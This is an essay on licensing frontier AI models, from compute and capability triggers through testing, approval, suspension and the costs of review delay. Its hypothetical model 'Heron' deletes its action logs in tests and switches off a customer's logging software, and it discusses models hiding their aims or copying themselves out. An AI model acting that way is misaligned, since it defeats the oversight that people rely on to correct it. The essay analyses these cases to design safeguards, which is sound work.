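A capability trigger would cover any model that can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, even if it was cheap to train. EU law already contains a version of this trigger. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that they do.

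A developer can contest the presumption with benchmark results or forecasts, but it has to prove its case. The European Commission will not accept added safeguards as grounds for exempting a capable model. A licensing law should probably do the same, because the approval review is supposed to determine whether the safeguards are good enough.

Someone has to choose the tests and the threshold score. If the regulator publishes them, developers can check their own models, but they can also tune a model to score just below the threshold. Publishing detailed tests of hacking ability might also help attackers.

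In 2026, the US government chose to keep the criteria for its voluntary reviews secret. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", a term that the president's order does not define. Officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate". A developer may ask in advance whether its model qualifies, but the order sets no deadline for an answer.

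This uncertainty matters less while the reviews are voluntary. Under compulsory licensing, a company could break the law by releasing a model with no way of knowing that it needed permission. A fairer rule would keep the test questions secret but publish the abilities they measure. Any developer above a published compute threshold could be required to ask the regulator whether its model needs permission, and to wait for an answer before releasing it. The regulator would have a fixed time to answer.

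Capability triggers also come late, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can forecast benchmark scores from smaller models, but new abilities sometimes surprise them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous property brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. Requiring the same tests of every model above a low compute threshold would remove most of that incentive.

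It makes more sense to require permission for models that could do great harm *if* they were misaligned, and to examine their aims during the review. Misalignment itself would be a poor trigger because researchers disagree about how to measure it and a model that hid its aims would escape review.

### Designation by an official

The Commission can also designate an individual model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties apply once the Commission notifies the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

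This power can cover a distilled model or one that owes its abilities to a clever algorithm. Erben and colleagues see it as a reason the compute threshold need not be perfect. But officials may not learn that such a model exists until after its release, which is too late if its parameters are public. So the power works best alongside a duty to notify the regulator early.

### When a changed model needs new approval

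Developers keep changing their models after release, sometimes every week. The Commission treats a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main pretraining run starts, though the developer must keep assessing the risks. If a licensing law copied this definition without further conditions, one approval could cover years of retraining.

The Commission has a different rule for outsiders who modify someone else's model. They generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third as much compute as the original training, which for the example model means more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-R1 shows that training below such a threshold can still change a model substantially. If this kind of reasoning training takes 20% of the total compute, it takes only a quarter as much as the pretraining, so another company could add it to a base model without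 crossing the one-third threshold.

Smaller changes can matter too. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 45% to 68%. The amount of compute also does not indicate whether fine-tuning taught a model politeness or how to make a pathogen.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. An evaluator could compare the original and modified versions' abilities across many tasks, or their answers to the same questions. Measures such as the amount of extra training would take fewer resources, but researchers would first have to show that they predict changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the cut-off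 to policymakers because there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one.

Added tools, like those in Auto-GPT, and longer run times raise a further problem because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and AI agents is often hard to define. An approval could avoid this difficulty by stating the conditions it covers, including the tools, the run-time computation and the level of human supervision.

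A regulator could handle changes in three ways:

| Option | What the developer does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh approval | Waits for a new decision before making the change | Officials can stop a dangerous change | Slow, and may delay urgent safety fixes |
| Notice | Tells the regulator and goes ahead | Cheap, and gives officials a record | Harm may come before anyone reads the notice |
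| Pre-agreed range | Makes any change that stays within limits approved earlier | Allows frequent updates under some control | Someone must define the limits in advance |

Requiring new approval for every update would overwhelm a regulator. If 15 frontier models each changed weekly, the regulator would receive 780 applications a year. But if developers only had to notify the regulator of updates, a developer could win approval for a cautious model and then change it substantially.

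The third option already exists for medical devices that contain AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks a manufacturer to describe the changes it plans, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews this plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. Some other changes still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

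Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to limit in advance how much fine-tuning will alter a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. The regulator would therefore have to set limits on test results as well as on the planned changes. Before each update, the developer would rerun an agreed set of tests and hold the update back if any result fell outside the limits. It should compare each version with the one that officials approved rather than the previous one, or many small changes could add up to a large one unnoticed. The tests would still miss any change they did not measure.

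A sensible regime would probably combine all three options. Routine updates could go ahead within the agreed range, and adding a new tool of a familiar kind might require only a notice. The developer would need fresh approval before letting the model act unsupervised in a new setting, greatly increasing its run-time computation, or giving it a major new round of training.

### The stage at which permission applies

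A government also has to decide which steps need permission. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how separate licences could work. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. One licence could also cover the whole process, or a deployment licence could depend on how safely the company had trained the model.

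Requiring permission before training can prevent a dangerous model from being built, and lets officials check the developer's security before there is a model to steal. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that a model will cross a compute threshold. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing, but they don't have to wait for permission. The regulator would have little evidence about the model itself, so it would mostly be judging the company and its plans, which is the role of a developer licence.

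**Before internal deployment.** The developer can test the model by this point, but a misaligned model could already do harm inside the company. EU rules cover some internal uses, such as those essential to a service for outside customers, but they might well not cover a model that only helps with the company's own research.

Internal deployment is hard to define, because testing a model means using it. A workable rule might allow tests in isolated systems but require approval before the model could change the company's code, handle other models' parameters or run experiments unsupervised. Requiring approval for these uses would slow the company's AI research, so developers would probably resist it more than a check before public release.

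Officials who review a model before external deployment can examine the finished product, including its safeguards and the tools that customers will get. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor use and withdraw the model later. The EU does not require developers to wait for approval, though *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to restrict access to models since 2 August 2026.

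A model approved to run on a company's servers may be unsafe if its parameters are published. Once people can download the parameters, the developer can no longer monitor how they use the model, limit how much computation it uses at run time, or fix a fault in every copy. Users can also remove the safeguards through fine-tuning. Approval for hosted use should therefore not automatically include permission to publish the parameters.

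The EU exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork because they support research and let outsiders examine them. To qualify, the developer must let anyone use, change and share the model for free. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, but the EU does not require separate permission to publish those either.

A licensing law could let developers freely publish models below the frontier but require a second approval to publish the most capable ones. Before granting it, officials could have experts try to remove the model's safeguards and add dangerous skills, then judge the altered model. Officials could also ask the developer to run the model on its own servers for several months first, so that researchers have time to find faults while the developer can still withdraw it.

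## From application to revocation

*Certified Safe* describes an approval process in enough detail to follow a model through it. The regulator is a hypothetical US agency, the Federal AI Administration. Suppose a company wants to build a model called Heron, using 3 × 10²⁶ training operations, and sell it to businesses as an agent that writes and runs code. Customers will use Heron over the internet, and its parameters will stay on the company's servers.

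### Before training

The company starts by reporting how much compute it plans to use. The scheme covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though officials can also include a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design. The company would be wise to talk to the agency before then, because the company will eventually have to prove that Heron is safe, and both sides may need time to work out how.

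The agency then appoints a board of independent machine-learning experts, senior inspectors and any consultants the board asks for. This board makes the decisions until final approval. It also sets the level of supervision, which would be higher for an inexperienced company or an untried design.

To get permission to train Heron, the company files an application containing:

- a full description of the model, its training data and its planned use
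- a schedule showing how much compute each stage of training will take
- forecasts of Heron's test scores at several points during training, with margins of error
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecasts
- proof that the data centres can keep out the kinds of attacker likely to want the model

The board uses the forecasts to decide how much protection the training run needs. The company has good reason to be accurate, because forecasting too high means paying for security it doesn't need and forecasting too low risks a forced pause. But the forecasts only cover what Heron will be able to do. The company might predict Heron's coding scores almost exactly without knowing whether the finished model would sabotage its operators.

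If the board cannot verify the forecasts, it will probably refuse the application. Otherwise it issues an authorisation that specifies the schedule, the data centres and the precautions, and the company can begin.

### While the model trains

Training takes months, and the agency uses that time to prepare for the final review, which shortens the wait afterwards.

Inspectors check that the company is keeping to its authorisation. The company periodically saves and tests a copy of the unfinished model. Suppose, a third of the way through training, Heron can already break into computer networks as well as any existing model. The company must then revise its forecasts and strengthen its security. The board can halt the run if it would not have authorised such a capable model under those precautions.

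Meanwhile the agency takes the lead in drafting Heron's certification basis, and the company plans an experiment for each requirement. Aviation requirements can be very exact. For example, emergency lights must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators add special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 such conditions.

*Certified Safe* calls for each requirement for an AI model to be specific and testable, and for the whole list to be comprehensive. These aims conflict. "Heron must refuse 99% of the requests on this list of hacking tasks" is easy to test but leaves out most of what could go wrong. "Heron must not undermine its operators" covers far more, but nobody knows how to test it fully. The scheme relies more on broad principles in the early years, because a list of narrow requirements can give an illusion of safety.

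### The evidence

Once Heron is trained, the company runs the planned experiments and files the results as they arrive, so officials can start checking before the last test ends.

*Capability evaluations* measure what Heron can do, such as whether it can break into a practice network. Testers have to try hard to get its best performance, using the methods customers will have, because a model that fails when asked plainly may succeed with a better prompt or extra software around it.

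*Tests of behaviour* measure what Heron tends to do when it has the chance. Testers might give it a task that it can finish faster by switching off a monitoring program, and count how often it switches the program off.

*Safeguards testing* checks the barriers between a dangerous ability and a user. If Heron can write malicious software but has been trained to refuse, testers try to trick it into helping.

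*Security audits* check whether someone could steal the model. Anthropic (2026) proposes a regulatory framework in which developers would regularly attack their own defences, including by posing as a disloyal employee, and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found.

The company combines all this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Certified Safe* suggests drawing the argument as a tree, as engineers do in industries such as railways and submarines. The top of the tree might be the claim that Heron will not do serious harm before its operators can stop it. The company splits this into smaller claims: that Heron cannot copy itself to an outside server, that monitors would catch it planting faults in customers' code, and that staff can shut it down within minutes. It then lists the evidence under each claim.

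A tree makes it easier to see which claims have little support and how doubts add up. If the conclusion depends on five independent claims and the board is 95% sure of each, it should be only 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Overlapping safeguards help, because the conclusion can then hold even if one claim is false. A missing branch is harder to deal with, because the conclusion could be false even if every claim in the tree is true. This could happen if nobody thought of Heron persuading an employee to copy its parameters.

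The board may ask for more evidence, or decide that Heron cannot meet a requirement. The company can then retrain the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or ask for approval of a narrower use. If Heron behaves badly when it browses the internet unsupervised, for example, the company might offer it without internet access. That would be quicker than retraining, but Heron would still have the tendency, so safety would depend on the restriction working.

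### Who does the testing

In *Certified Safe*, the developer runs most of the tests and the government checks its work. Officials watch some experiments and repeat a sample of them, preferably without telling the company which ones. They also have full access to the model and can run their own tests. This arrangement uses the developer's knowledge and needs fewer government staff. It also gives the developer the most opportunity to hide an awkward result, or to submit one model and release another.

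*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates *compliance*, whether a developer follows its own safety plan, from *adequacy*, whether the plan is good enough. A company could pass a compliance audit by fully following a weak plan. ARI would therefore have officials both test models and inspect companies. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while inspections can show that the company never ran a test.

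A second option is for government staff to do the main tests themselves. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology comment on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) thinks this could be quicker to set up than a system of private assessors and easier to keep independent. She argues that private assessors are useful when there is too much work for the government, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers can also work more closely with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

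They would need much more money, though. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and says it needs at least $100 million a year. Khan expects experts to be the scarcest resource, and AI companies can pay them far more. Many would have to come from the companies they would examine, so she wants rules on conflicts of interest and on moving between the regulator and the companies. Sexton also worries that a White House could use its control over releases for reasons unrelated to safety.

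The third option is to license private bodies, called *independent verification organisations*, to examine developers. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, an applicant would file a plan describing its tests, staff and methods, and prove its independence from the AI industry. A licensed organisation would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified proved to have inadequate protections. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

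Fathom, which promotes such organisations, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than a test fixed in law could change. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the flexibility for a similar reason and supports letting verifiers judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. ARI would never delegate that judgement, because it affects what the public standard should be.

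The obvious weakness is that developers would pay the organisations that examine them. Anthropic, which would be one of the customers, warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones in high-stakes cases. ARI would pass fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a verifier's income from any one developer, and rotate verifiers. It would also make verifiers liable for negligence once the government relies on their work.

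As an intermediate option, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using existing government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

Starting with government testers makes sense while there are so few developers, and ARI recommends it because no mature market of private verifiers exists. ARI expects that the government could keep its expertise but might eventually have too few staff for the volume of work. If so, private verifiers could take over some routine checks, while officials kept testing enough models themselves to notice when a verifier's work was poor.

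### What the developer has to prove

Under approval regulation, the developer bears the burden of proof, so a model stays off the market if the evidence about it is unclear. Suppose Heron deletes the logs of its own actions in 2 out of 400 tests, and the company blames the test software. The board can withhold approval until the company shows that this explanation is right, for instance by fixing the software and running the tests again.

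When a government has only an emergency power to stop models, it has to make the case for using that power, rather than the developer having to make the case for release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The bill's definition of catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Two deleted logs would fall far short of that, so Heron would go on sale.

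Officials also need to decide how safe a model must be, regardless of who has to prove it. They could set a fixed limit on risk, such as less than a one-in-100,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe. This treats all developers equally, but nobody can currently calculate that probability for a model like Heron. A regulator can instead set limits on test scores, which it can at least measure.

Officials could instead compare Heron with models already in use and approve it if it is no more dangerous. They can run the same tests on both, which makes this standard fairly practical. However, they would be relying on their earlier decisions having been right. The total risk would also grow with each approval. If 15 models each have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent, there is about a 1.5% chance that at least one of them will. And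 a comparison offers little guidance if Heron can do things no earlier model could.

A looser standard would require that Heron pose no unreasonable risk. Officials could then consider evidence that does not fit a numerical test, but companies would find it harder to predict what officials will decide. Anthropic's framework has a standard of this kind, under which the government could act against models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards in place.

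What counts as a reasonable risk may depend on the benefits. The House bill would have verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Taken literally, this would allow a model expected to produce $50 billion of benefits despite a 1% chance of causing $4 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is only $40 billion. A regulator that weighs benefits should therefore also set a maximum acceptable risk that applies however large the benefits are.

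*Certified Safe* combines exact requirements with judgement. Heron must meet every item in its certification basis, and the board then considers whether the model as a whole is ready for release. ARI would add a rule that each new set of standards must protect the public at least as well as the last, so that commercial pressure could not gradually weaken them.

### If the deadline passes

Developers want to know how long a review will take, and a deadline gives officials a reason to finish it. The law also has to specify what happens if officials miss the deadline.

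OpenAI's proposal, published in June 2026, would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan concludes that this is more like a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule than a gate. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits might discipline developers in most cases, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She thinks the deadline makes this worse because the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. She does see a legitimate reason for the design, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

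The choice of default matters most when an agency receives more applications than it can review. Suppose it has two teams and each takes 60 days to review a model, so they finish about 12 reviews a year. If 18 applications arrive and missing the deadline means approval, about six models reach the public without a completed review. If missing the deadline means the ban continues, those six are still waiting at the end of the year, and the next applicant waits about six months for its review to start.

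Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. For Heron, the agency might get 30 more days if it explained in writing what it still had to check. That leaves open what happens after the extension. For a licensing regime to work, the ban should continue, and the company should be able to ask a court to order a decision. Otherwise an underfunded agency would approve models by failing to decide.

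The law could also make missed deadlines less common. It could pause the deadline while the company answers questions, so that the company gains nothing by stalling. ControlAI, a campaign group, would automatically approve applications of a licensed model that are substantially similar to ones already licensed and not significantly more capable, which would leave officials more time for new risks.

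### After approval

After Heron passes, the agency issues two documents. The *model deployment card* lists the approved uses, and every other use is illegal. The agency can also use the card to require emergency shutdown procedures, outside monitoring or security at the data centres. The *instructions for continued safety* list what the company must keep doing while Heron is in use.

The agency might approve the release in stages, like the phases of a drug trial. Sexton would give early access to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, who could use a model like Heron to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had access to it. He also wants decisions to have time limits and to be as reversible as possible. For instance, Heron's first approval might last only three months.

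*Certified Safe* calls for repeated tests after release, using the newest methods for drawing out a model's capabilities. It also calls for visits by inspectors, more often for riskier models.

The company also has to report incidents, including near misses. Suppose that two months after release, a customer discovers Heron switched off the customer's logging software during a night of unsupervised work. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". This includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Heron evaded a customer's controls rather than its developer's, and did no obvious damage, so the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. A broader definition would capture more warnings but also many trivial faults. Khan expects long arguments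 over where to draw the line, and notes that a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks still lacked a settled definition four years later.

If the company does report the incident, officials can compare it with the deleted logs from the original tests. They may now want to suspend Heron while they investigate. How easily they can do so varies a great deal between proposals:

| Proposal | Who can stop a model in use | Grounds | How long the restriction lasts |
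|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | The regulator | Results of an inspection | No automatic end |
| Anthropic (one option) | A court, at the regulator's request | A listed violation, such as an inadequate evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Temporary measures end after a set period unless a court upholds them |
| ARI (emergency power) | Named senior officials | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for more time |
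| Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (FRONTIER Act) | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |

Only *Certified Safe* would require the company to keep justifying the model's continued use. Under the emergency powers, officials would have to treat one night of strange behavior as a sign of imminent disaster, and the model would return to service if they could not prove that disaster was close. A licensing law could avoid this by letting the regulator suspend an approval when new evidence undermines the safety case, with a quick hearing to protect the company. Heron's approval rested partly on the claim that monitors would catch it misbehaving, and the incident gives officials a reason to doubt that claim.

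Anthropic also offers an option that would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Officials could step in only if the required reports were missing, the outside evaluation was inadequate, or the company or evaluator had found a significant danger. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But if a properly qualified evaluator had wrongly cleared Heron, officials who spotted the mistake could do nothing about it.

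Suspension suits a problem that the company may be able to fix. The FRONTIER Act would require each emergency order to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. If the company cannot fix Heron, or lied to get its approval, the agency can revoke the approval permanently. Anthropic's framework includes a wider penalty that is close to suspending a developer licence. The developer would be banned from releasing any further covered models until it had corrected its violations.

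Fines have to be large to deter companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A company that earned $20 million a day in profit from Heron could pay the maximum fine for one violation and still keep $10 million a day, although the bill also makes wilful violations a crime. Anthropic suggests fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated offences. ARI would protect developers from punishment for a truthful disclosure alone, so that they are not afraid to report problems.

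The company can appeal. If it is challenging a refusal, the model should stay off the market until the appeal is decided. The decision needs to come quickly, because rivals may overtake Heron within months. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer facing an emergency order an expedited hearing, then review by a federal court in Washington. Judges would be poorly placed to redo the technical assessment, but they could check whether the officials had followed the law, considered the evidence and treated similar models alike. To check this, they would need the board's written reasons.

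## Weighing a wrong approval against delay

A safety review delays a model's benefits even when the model passes, because nobody can use it while officials examine it. A regulator therefore has to weigh the harm a dangerous model could do against the good a safe one would do during the review.

### The break-even chance of danger

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if it is safe and a harm H if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is p. Refusing approval brings neither. The expected result of release is then (1 − p) × B − p × H, which is above zero only if

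p < B / (B + H)

If the harm and the benefit are the same size, release is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below 50%. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the limit is about 9%, and if it is 1,000 times the benefit, the limit is about 0.1%. A developer that would bear only part of the harm would accept a higher chance of danger.

When H is much larger than B, the limit depends almost entirely on how large people think the harm could be. Someone who imagines a disaster ten times worse will set a limit about ten times stricter. Carpenter and Ezell say that anyone who imagines a worst case should also consider how people would probably respond to it, which may lower H.

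The chance of danger, p, is just as hard to estimate. To be 95% confident from experience alone that fewer than one model in 1,000 is dangerous, officials would need a record of about 3,000 comparable models that had all proved safe. Running 3,000 tests on one model would not be a substitute, because it would add only one model to that record. In practice p would be a judgement, and the formula mainly helps show which assumption two people disagree about.

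### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a dangerous product or hold back a safe one. Critics of the FDA call these mistakes *type 1* and *type 2* errors, terms taken from statistics. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that officials try much harder to avoid wrong approvals because the victims are visible. Reporters can interview the parents of a child who died from a drug's side effects, but if a child dies because a drug is still under review, the parents may never learn that it existed.

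The critique quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

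Officials face blame for delay when the people waiting are organised, as AIDS patients were in the 1980s. An AI regulator would probably hear more complaints about delay than the FDA does, since the developer and its customers would know which model they were waiting for. Some victims of delay would still not know to complain. A hospital whose records were stolen, for example, might never find out that a model under review could have spotted the weakness in its network.

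### Deciding now or waiting

The formula allows only approval or rejection, but officials can also wait and collect more evidence. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004), written two decades before his work on AI, describes approval as an *optimal stopping problem*, in which the regulator at every moment either approves the product or keeps studying it.

In his model, a drug has a fixed danger μ, the rate at which it harms people, which the agency does not know. The harm observed in trials by time t is

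X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where the last term is random noise. The agency starts with a guess about μ and improves it as results arrive. If the variance of that first guess is s, the uncertainty left at time t is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

For example, if s and σ² are both 1 and time is in months, uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.50 after one month, 0.33 after two and 0.25 after three. The agency learns less from each extra month of study than from the one before.

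In the model, the agency approves a drug once its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is strict at first and loosens as uncertainty shrinks, approaching the point where the benefits equal the danger. A drug that looks worth approving on today's estimate can therefore still be worth holding back, because the next results might change the estimate. Very quick approvals are rare, and some products are never approved or formally rejected. Pressure from organised patients makes approval more valuable to the agency and shortens the wait.

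Carpenter assumes that the agency cannot take back an approval. The real FDA can withdraw a drug, but doing so doesn't repair the agency's reputation. By the time the drug has hurt enough people to justify withdrawal, the public has concluded that the agency blundered.

Waiting is only useful if it produces information. Drug trials produce it fairly steadily. *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2007) adds rare but stark events to the evidence and shows that these can make the regulator err more often. Evidence about a misaligned AI model may well look like this, with hundreds of uneventful tests and then one in which the model deletes its logs.

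### What drug delay has cost

Critics of the FDA use the term *drug lag* for the time between a drug's introduction abroad and its approval in the United States. In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), Wardell reported that among new drugs introduced in both Britain and the United States since 1962, about twice as many had come out first in Britain as in the United States, often years earlier. He wrote that the FDA had also delayed research. In 1969 an FDA official stopped a company from testing whether aspirin prevents second heart attacks, and a government institute started much the same study five years later.

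The best-known example of drug lag is the beta blockers, a family of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain. According to Econlib, an online economics library, it was slow to approve others partly because it feared that long-term use might cause tumours. Wardell estimated that one of these drugs, practolol, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors made the best use of it after heart attacks, but he did not show how he reached this number. Practolol was known to be toxic, though he thought the risk was small and controllable compared with the benefit.

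The estimate for another beta blocker, timolol, has a clearer basis. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after researchers had published a successful trial. The agency's own figures implied that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, calculated that the seven-month delay had led to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. He also gave a figure of 45,000 to 70,000 by counting the delay from 1974, when there was already some clinical evidence that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks.

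The larger figure is based on the assumptions that officials should have acted on the earlier evidence and that doctors would have immediately prescribed the drug widely. Gieringer also acknowledges that propranolol was already on sale. Doctors could legally have given it to the same patients, although they were usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for a use the FDA had not approved.

He then estimated how many deaths result from delays to new drugs in general. He looked at diseases such as high blood pressure and stroke, for which death rates had fallen between 1950 and 1977, and asked doctors and pharmacologists how much of the fall was due to new drugs. In a population of 200 million, his estimates imply that by the end of the period these drugs were preventing 100,000 to 200,000 deaths a year. That number had grown by roughly 3,700 to 7,600 each year. If every improvement had come a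 year late, 37,000 to 76,000 more people would have died per decade. He arrived at 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade after allowing for delays of 8 to 19 months and leaving tuberculosis out of the lower figures.

Gieringer called his disease figures "best guess" estimates. He assumed that a drug's benefits start when the FDA approves it, but doctors underused blood pressure drugs for more than a decade until a public campaign promoted them. Most of the drugs behind the falling death rates also dated from before 1962, when FDA reviews were fairly quick. On the other hand, he left out nonfatal illness and any drugs that companies never brought to market because of the rules.

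To estimate the harm that regulation prevented, Gieringer listed the major accidents with new drugs reported worldwide from 1950 to 1980. They caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries, including about 1,000 deaths and 1,000 injuries among Americans. He estimated that the United States would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries if it had matched the casualty rate of other developed countries. He concluded that strict regulation prevented about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

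This comparison probably understates what approval achieves. The other countries also regulated drugs, so it measures the value of being stricter than Europe or Japan rather than the value of approval itself. It also leaves out dangerous drugs that companies dropped because they expected the FDA to demand tests.

Gieringer found only one major disaster that the FDA had averted by withholding approval, and he thought luck was partly responsible. The agency was still reviewing thalidomide, a sedative, when news came from West Germany that it caused birth defects. More laboratory work might not have revealed the problem, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show it. The delay protected Americans because people in other countries had already taken the drug. An AI regulator would get no such warning about a model that its developer released everywhere on the same day, unless a similar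 model was already in use.

These figures are also old. The Harvard Gazette reports that a 1992 law required the FDA to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or lose funding. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than a quarter of new drugs approved since 1997 came through the agency's fast-track programme.

The harm from a single wrong approval can also outweigh the benefit of years of faster access. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of the risk of heart attacks. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. Another FDA official objected that the estimate came from a mathematical model full of assumptions. The historical record shows that delay can kill thousands of people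 without anyone noticing, but it does not settle whether the FDA has been too strict overall.

### A review measured against a model's life

Frontier models go out of date much faster than drugs, so a short review can take up a large part of a model's commercial life. If a new model replaces the old one every 120 days, a 90-day review takes up three-quarters of that time. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *Out of Control*, says that models often come and go in 10 to 15 months, which would make the shares considerably smaller:

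| Length of review | Replaced after 120 days | Replaced after 10 months | Replaced after 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| 45 days | 37.5% | 15% | 10% |
| 90 days | 75% | 30% | 20% |

These percentages overstate the loss if every developer faces the same review. If each new model arrives 30 days late, so does its replacement, and each model still has 120 days on the market. Customers use the previous model for the first 30 days of each cycle and miss the new model's improvements during that time. A developer loses a quarter of its sales period only if its rivals can release without waiting.

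The estimate of delay should also include only the time the review adds. If the developer would have spent 20 of the 30 days on its own tests anyway, and officials work alongside it, the extra delay is 10 days, or 8% of a 120-day life. This is a good reason to start the review during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

Whether a given delay is worthwhile depends on how much the review can find. Take the 120-day model, with H = 1,000 B and a 0.08% chance of danger, which is just low enough to justify release. Suppose that a review catches half of all dangerous models and never rejects a safe one, that the benefits accrue evenly over the 120 days, and that any dangerous model it misses does its full harm. The expected results are:

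| Decision | Expected result, as a share of B |
|---|---|
| Release now | +20% |
| Release after a 30-day review | +35% |
| Release after a 45-day review | +22% |
| Release after a 90-day review | −15% |

As Carpenter's theory would suggest, the 30-day review is the best choice even though the model already meets the formula's limit. The 90-day review is worse than never releasing the model, because too little of its useful life is left to justify the remaining risk. If the 30-day review caught only one dangerous model in ten, the result would fall to about +3%, and releasing at once would be better. A regulator that merely repeated the developer's tests could easily do more harm than good.

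A delay also holds up uses that protect people. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them, and the *Out of Control* article adds medical uses such as reading scans, flagging rare diseases and speeding up drug discovery. If defenders could use a new model to fix 1,000 serious flaws a month, a 30-day review would leave those flaws open for another month. Attackers who already had a comparable model could exploit the flaws during that time, but the review would also keep the new model from attackers who didn't have one.

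Giving selected defenders early access would avoid much of this loss. The newsletter describes this as reasonable, and some supporters of mandatory review also want it. It would help less with medical uses, which depend on a model reaching many hospitals and laboratories. Where the possible harm is very large, even substantial defensive benefits don't justify much more risk. If counting them doubled B, the limit in the example would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

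### The objections in 2026

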